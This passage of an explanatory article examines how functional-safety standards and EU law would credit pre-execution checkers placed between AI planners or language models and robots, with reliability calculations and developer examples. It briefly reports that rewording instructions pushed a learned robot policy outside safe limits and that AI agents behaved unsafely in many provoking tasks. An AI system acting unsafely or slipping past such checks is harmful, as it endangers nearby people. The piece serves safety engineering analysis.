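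Waymo had already recalled software over how its cars behaved around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company found a fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going, and that it updated the software on 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 cars. The January case happened eight weeks after that update, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March.

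A bystander cannot tell the software fault from the agent's wrong answer, because in both cases the car stops and then passes the bus. Only a log of the questions and answers can show which one occurred. The two need different repairs, since new driving software does not correct an agent who misreads an image.

### Braking first, asking later

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how Waymo's cars and remote agents divide the work in an emergency. A Waymo car hit a student who was on foot. According to the NTSB, the car continued braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. After it had stopped, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

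The cause of the collision is unknown because the investigation is still open. But the braking did not depend on the agent, who would have reacted far too slowly. The agent handled the less urgent tasks of calling for help and finding a better place for the car to wait.

Waymo writes that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. On a fast road, this is usually safer than stopping in the lane. But if a pedestrian is lying under the car or against a wheel, any movement could be fatal, and the car should stay where it is. Pulling over is therefore a safe fallback only if the car has classified the collision correctly. Even a well-tested pull-over manoeuvre would be dangerous if the car detects a person underneath it as a minor bump.

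Slow human approval may work well here. Once the car has stopped, someone could look through its cameras before it moves again, and on a quiet street waiting a few seconds does little harm. On a motorway the wait is itself dangerous, so the car would need to detect a trapped person without human help.

### Why these cases give no failure rates

The school bus case disproves the claim that these cars always ignore dangerous advice, but it cannot show how often they follow it. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many questions the agents answer, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help.

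Waymo's published figures give almost no indication of how many questions its remote agents answer. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so the agents would give about 40,000 answers a week if they answered one question every 100 miles, but only about 400 at one every 10,000 miles. A single known mistake would imply a very different error rate in each case. The size of the staff hardly narrows the range. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, which provides roughly ten seconds of agent time per mile driven. If an answer takes ten seconds, the agents could handle up to one question per mile, but they may spend most of their shifts waiting.

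Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. If that is right, it is important evidence about the service as a whole, but it reflects the combined effect of the driving software, the remote agents and the choice of roads. It also leaves out incidents without a crash, such as passing a school bus. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This is a share of the requests, so their total number may not have fallen.

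Even comparing driverless cars with human drivers is difficult. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, and the NTSB identifies only the Waymo car as driverless, but the comparison also requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters.

Both AI-planned drives on Mars succeeded, but two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78%. The drives show that AI-planned waypoints can pass JPL's checks and take a rover where it was meant to go. Finding out whether they do so as reliably as waypoints chosen by people will take many more drives and a record of how often reviewers had to correct each kind of plan.

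## What safety standards and practitioners credit to a non-real-time checker

The companies behind these vehicles publish too little for anyone to calculate how often their checks fail, and engineers who certify machines require that number. In their field, functional safety, a component counts towards protecting people only if its designer can state what it does, how rarely it fails, how quickly it reacts in the worst case, and how independent it is of whatever it guards against. A typical pre-execution checker meets only the first of these requirements, though it may still earn some credit.

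### How a component qualifies

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 13849-1 applies similar ideas to machine controls. Under both, the designer identifies a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm, and uses the risk to determine how reliable it must be. IEC 61508 grades reliability in safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849-1 in performance levels, from PL a to PL e. PL d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not act when needed, so a scanner fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count towards this limit.

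For the tote robot, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Requirement | Certified protective stop | Typical pre-execution checker |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function | Stop the drive when a person enters the scanner's field | Refuse actions that break a listed rule |
| Reliability | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour | Unknown, apart from results on test sets |
| Worst-case response time | Fixed and measured | Averages and percentiles only |
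| Independence | Its own sensor and circuit | Often the same computer and camera as the planner |

Designers can calculate how often hardware will fail from the failure rates of its parts, how the parts back each other up, and the share of faults that built-in diagnostics detect. Software does not wear out but may contain mistakes from the start, so designers cannot calculate its failure rate this way. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how to develop software, with written requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement. An engineer could develop a short rule checker this way, but could hardly do so for a language model that interprets the rules, because its answers do not trace back to written requirements.

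ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for systems that contain a component nobody can certify in this way. It describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch from the complex component to a simpler recovery function, much as in the Simplex architecture. The complex component can then have a lower level of assurance than the hazard would otherwise require, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must still meet the full level. A pre-execution checker could be one of the less assured components without weakening the safety argument, but it would not strengthen it.

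Zheng and colleagues, who want a Simplex layer beneath machines that use foundation models, draw the same boundary. They treat these models as assistants whose output other components check wherever someone can specify correct output. They add that even a formally verified property of a model is useful in practice only if someone connects it to the whole system's requirements.

### What the 2025 robot standard asks for

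Until 2025, ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, required safety-related control functions to meet performance level d (PL d) and to be built so that a single fault would not disable them. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, the new edition largely replaces this rule with a list of safety functions, each with its own default level. A designer who chooses a different level must carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

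The table lists some of these defaults with the highest failure rate each level allows. The last column gives the number of test hours without a dangerous failure needed to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence.

| Function | Default level | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Limit on reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) | PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
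| Emergency stop | PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| Controls of very weak robots (Class I) | usually PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, presumably because a person operates it as a backup, while people near the robot rely on the protective stop to act automatically.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, has separate clauses on limiting a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory annex on measuring them. The clearance calculation uses these values and the longest reaction time, so it cannot include a checker whose maximum reaction time is unknown.

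The other safety functions that ISO names concern matters such as speed, standstill and restarting, and none concerns whether a task makes sense. One of them, single point of control, does help a checker, because it prevents a second source from starting the robot while someone controls it locally. But the standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults. It doesn't cover the kitchen robot that carries a hot pan past a child, and separate standards cover driverless trucks like the tote robot.

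A draft of the new edition of ISO 10218 offered designers several ways to reach the required level. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) lists one that needs no second channel if the calculated rate stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. A checker on a single ordinary computer would be hard to qualify this way, because demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 6.8 million hours, and the calculation that normally replaces such a test needs failure data that rarely exists for an ordinary computer.

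### Why tests alone fall short

The figure of three million hours follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁶ or more at 95% confidence, this probability must be no higher than 5% when λ is 10⁻⁶. That requires

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours,

or about 342 years. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would need nearly three and a half years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and a software update that might affect the function would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

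Tests that count demands instead of hours can be much shorter. In 1,100 trials of the conveyor experiment by D'Agati and colleagues, a check in the controller blocked every command that arrived after a pause. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate is therefore at most about 0.27% per demand, or 0.35% by the more cautious Wilson interval. If a pause caught a waiting command once a day on a real line, a failure rate of 0.27% per demand would mean about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, more than a hundred times the upper limit of PL d.

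The controller's test may well be far better than that, and its failure rate could be zero, but there are too few trials to establish this. At one demand a day, a rate below 10⁻⁶ an hour means fewer than one failure in about 42,000 demands. Running 125,000 trials without a failure would demonstrate that, and would take about a day and a half at one trial a second.

But the trials would have to resemble the demands that occur in operation. Repeating the same pause on the same network 125,000 times gives almost no evidence about a controller that restarts or a network that drops every third message. The problem is worse for a checker that interprets scenes, because nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of everything a planner might propose, and a warehouse will produce commands unlike the 100 unsafe ones that SafeGate refused.

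### Up to tenfold credit for an ordinary control system

The chemical industry has long had to decide how much credit to give a useful component that does not meet the requirements for a safety function. Its standard, IEC 61511, treats protection as a series of layers around a hazardous process. The engineer estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails to stop it.

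The innermost layer is the ordinary control system, which keeps the plant running and is not built to the safety standard. A designer may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective action by this system. Ed Marszal of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, who works on the standard's committee, gives the example of a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through a tube. If the flow drops, the tube overheats and may burst. The control system can respond by turning the burner down to a minimum flame, and a separate safety system shuts the burner off if that does not help. Turning the burner down can avoid a slow and expensive restart, but designers must assume in their risk calculations that it fails at least one time in ten.

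IEC 61511 was written for the process industries, so its limit is only a guide for robots. It still fits the pre-execution checker well, because the checker resembles the process control systems the limit covers. Both run on ordinary equipment, usually work, and sit above a certified function that acts if they fail.

According to Marszal, even the tenfold credit requires documentation, regular testing, protection against tampering and control of changes. If an operator edits a checker's rules every week, someone has to review each edit.

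The standard also allows at most two elements of an accident sequence, including the fault that starts it, to depend on the same control system. If a control-loop failure reduces the flow, the designer may credit only one protective layer in that system, but if a pump failure reduces it, the designer may credit two. On a robot, the hazardous plan usually comes from the same computer that runs the checker. In that case, by analogy, the designer could credit either the checker or a video monitor on that computer, but not both.

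The layer also needs its own sensor. If a faulty flow meter caused the problem, the designer cannot count on the same meter to detect it. Similarly, a checker that reads the planner's description of the scene may not detect a problem caused by an error in that description.

A second copy of the checker gives limited extra protection. Marszal says that a control system with a standby controller is not redundant, because the standby takes over only if the system detects that the first controller has failed. A checker that wrongly approves a plan gives no sign of failure, so its backup would never start. Even if the backup did start, it would apply the same rules to the same data.

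### One camera for two layers

The independence of the two layers can matter more than the quality of either. Suppose a planner proposes 100 hazardous actions a year, the checker misses 3.8% of them, and the safety-rated layer fails to stop 1% of those the checker misses. The 3.8% is the miss rate from Qin and colleagues' simulation, not from a real robot, and the other two figures are invented.

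If the two layers fail independently, the expected number of harmful actions is

100 × 0.038 × 0.01 = 0.038 a year,

or about one every 26 years.

Suppose a tenth of the checker's misses have a cause that also disables the safety-rated layer below it, such as sunlight blinding a camera that both depend on. Of the 3.8 misses a year, 0.38 then get past both layers. The safety-rated layer stops 99% of the other 3.42, leaving 0.034. The total is 0.41 harmful actions a year, or one every two and a half years. That is about eleven times the rate if the layers failed independently, although neither layer's own performance needs to have changed much.

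| Share of the checker's misses with a shared cause | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.038 |
| 1% | 0.076 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| All | 3.8 |

With a 10% share, cutting the safety-rated layer's independent misses tenfold would lower the total only from 0.41 to 0.38. Giving that layer its own sensor would bring the total most of the way back to 0.038, which is a good reason to buy a separate scanner before a better checker.

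A designer who followed the tenfold limit could not use the 3.8% figure and would have to assume that the checker misses 10%. That gives 0.1 harmful actions a year if the layers are independent.

The checker is the only layer of protection against some hazards, such as a hot pan handed to a child at a permitted speed. If all 100 plans posed such hazards, 3.8 a year would get past the checker, or 10 under the tenfold limit.

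### How European law treats a checker

In the European Union, a checker's legal status depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or efficiency do not fulfil a safety function.

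A checker that only verifies whether an approved software version is running would probably not have a safety function under this definition. A checker sold to keep robots from injuring people probably would, provided it counts as AI. A program that compares values with a fixed list might not count as AI, although the regulation's new list of AI technologies includes symbolic AI and expert systems.

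The second half of the definition is harder to apply. A checker that wrongly approves a plan removes a protection but does not create the danger. Whether its failure "endangers" people may depend on how much the operator relied on the checker, for example by letting people walk closer to the robot.

A separate law, the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The new regulation's definition of a safety component includes software. It also requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these categories use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure safety functions. One covers safety components, and the other covers machines with embedded systems of this kind.

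This wording leaves open how the law would treat a checker like RoboGuard, whose language model writes new formulas for each scene while its parameters stay fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of what counts as evolving, and that the term is interpreted much more broadly than many technologists would assume. It may therefore cover such a model, even though an engineer might say that the model does not evolve. A company that wants to claim a safety function for a checker with a learned component would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

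The 2026 amendment also moves the detailed AI requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include logging, human oversight and risk management. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid two separate assessments, but notes that this depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

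In the meantime, ISO 10218:2025 is a firmer guide for industrial robots. Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer that follows it has been able to presume conformity with the parts of the Machinery Directive that the standard covers. That presumption applies to the older directive, which the regulation replaces four months after that date.

### One gate for plans and one for motion

Safety standards give little credit to a checker that does not run in real time, and practitioners disagree about its value. Kim and colleagues propose a decision gate for plans and an action gate for motion. They argue that neither can replace the other, because a filter on physical motion cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision.

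The best argument for the proposed design is a case in which its gates work together. A robot is carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. In the proposed design, a monitoring layer defines a zone around the child that the action gate can enforce, with a radius of 1 metre for a hot object rather than the 0.3 metres used for an ordinary collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it out of that zone. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

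This solves a problem with simple refusals, but it also makes the two gates depend on the same information. If the monitoring layer does not recognise that the pan is hot, the decision gate approves the plan and the action gate keeps a distance of only 0.3 metres. A single mistake then causes both gates to fail, as the blinded camera did in the example above.

Kim and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They want the gates to share no parameters or training objectives with the models they check, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this is hard when the gates use foundation models, because models from different companies often learn from the same data and may make the same mistakes. They call for ways to measure this dependence. Until these exist, a designer cannot know whether the shared fraction is 1% or 10%, a difference that changes the result more than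 fivefold in the invented example.

The proposed architecture also hasn't been tested in an experiment. For the action gate to count as a safety function, someone would still have to specify its required reliability and worst-case response time. A practical compromise might be to keep a certified stop with its own scanner below both gates and treat the larger zone around the child as an improvement on that stop.

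### Developers who leave safety to other parts

Some developers avoid the question of safety credit by claiming less for their checkers. RLSOK is an open-source checker for robots, and its developer writes in the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* that it does not replace functional safety, emergency stops, safety controllers or motion planning. It addresses the narrower problem that a software release can stay installed and running after someone has revoked its approval or changed the robot's configuration. RLSOK therefore compares the current state with the approved one just before a command goes out.

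The developer tested this on an emulated robot with five joints. The result was "would allow" with the approved controller active and "would block" after the developer replaced it with another controller for the same joints. No commands went to a robot, and the developer says "would allow" is neither permission to act nor a claim about physical safety. The developer also notes that the software does not record the configuration in one indivisible step, so the configuration could change while the program is reading it, which leaves a gap in a check designed to catch outdated approvals.

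The best argument for making the certified functions work without the checker is that its developer can then correct a rule the same afternoon without reopening the robot's safety assessment. The checker can use new models and rules while the safety-rated layer stays the same for years.

In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, Julio describes a similar arrangement called xZane. xZane compares each proposed action with limits the integrator has declared for the device, and a second layer reacts only to sensor readings. The device's own safety function runs underneath, so the language model is never in the safety-critical path. Julio has used xZane on a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner.

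Another developer replied that such a checker should come with published figures on how often it interrupts harmless work. His own safety test raised an alarm in about 4% of benign runs. At a thousand deliveries a day, that would be about 40 false alarms, and an operator who has to clear that many may well switch the checker off. Julio answered that the sensor-based layer can raise a false alarm only when a sensor reports a hazard that does not exist, for example because of dust or glare, and offered to share figures privately. The cause of such an alarm is easier to find than an error in a learned model, but an operator still needs to know how often it happens.

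The same developer reported that rewording an instruction pushed a learned policy outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 pairs of runs, although none of the instructions looked unsafe. This is a strong objection to checkers that read only text. It is weaker against xZane, which tests the parameters of the proposed action, unless that action is itself an instruction for a learned policy.

A disclaimer also doesn't prevent people from relying on a checker for safety. Suppose the operator of the tote robot notices that the checker has refused every dangerous plan for a year, and removes a barrier that slowed deliveries. The checker is now serving as a safety function, although nobody has shown that it is reliable enough. The risk assessment has to cover how the operator actually runs the robot, even if the checker's documentation excludes that use.

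### Policy enforcement as the missing layer

In *When Your Agent Has Arms*, van der Laan (2026) and Maurits Kaptein argue that the checker is itself a layer of safety that most robots lack. Kaptein founded Kyvvu, which sells such software. They write that a model may misinterpret instructions in its prompt, and that permissions cannot distinguish proper from improper uses of an allowed action. Run-time enforcement goes further by checking each proposed action in light of everything the system has done so far.

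Their strongest point is that a sequence of permitted steps can still end in a dangerous state. In their example, an AI system in a robotic assembly cell reads its sensors, detects an unusual pressure and takes a corrective action. It has permission for each step, but the outcome can be dangerous if a sensor is faulty or another system has supplied false information. A certified speed limit would not prevent this, because it tests only the current speed and keeps no record of how the system reached its decision. Traditional validation would not either, since nobody can test in advance every sequence that a language model might produce.

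This is a good case for a checker with a memory, but it does not establish that the checker is a safety layer as the standards use the term. The article cites two studies of AI agents, one of which found unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of the tasks designed to provoke it. Both studies were done in software, without machinery. They are evidence that agents need supervision, but they do not show how many accidents a checker would prevent.

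Much of the disagreement comes from the word "real-time". Van der Laan and Kaptein use it to mean that the check happens before the action, whereas a safety engineer means a guaranteed deadline. "Deterministic" causes similar confusion. Their policy engine gives the same score for the same input, which makes its decisions easy to audit, but the score may be consistently wrong, and the time taken to compute it may vary. In the faulty-sensor example, a deterministic engine that relied only on that sensor would approve the dangerous action every time.

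The article also presents run-time enforcement as a response to the AI Act's duties on risk management, logging and human oversight, which it says take effect in August 2026. For machinery, the equivalent requirements must now take effect by August 2028. A checker with a good log may well help a manufacturer meet them. Crediting the checker with even a tenfold reduction in risk would require different evidence, starting with its miss rate on a real machine and which sensors it shares with the layers around it.
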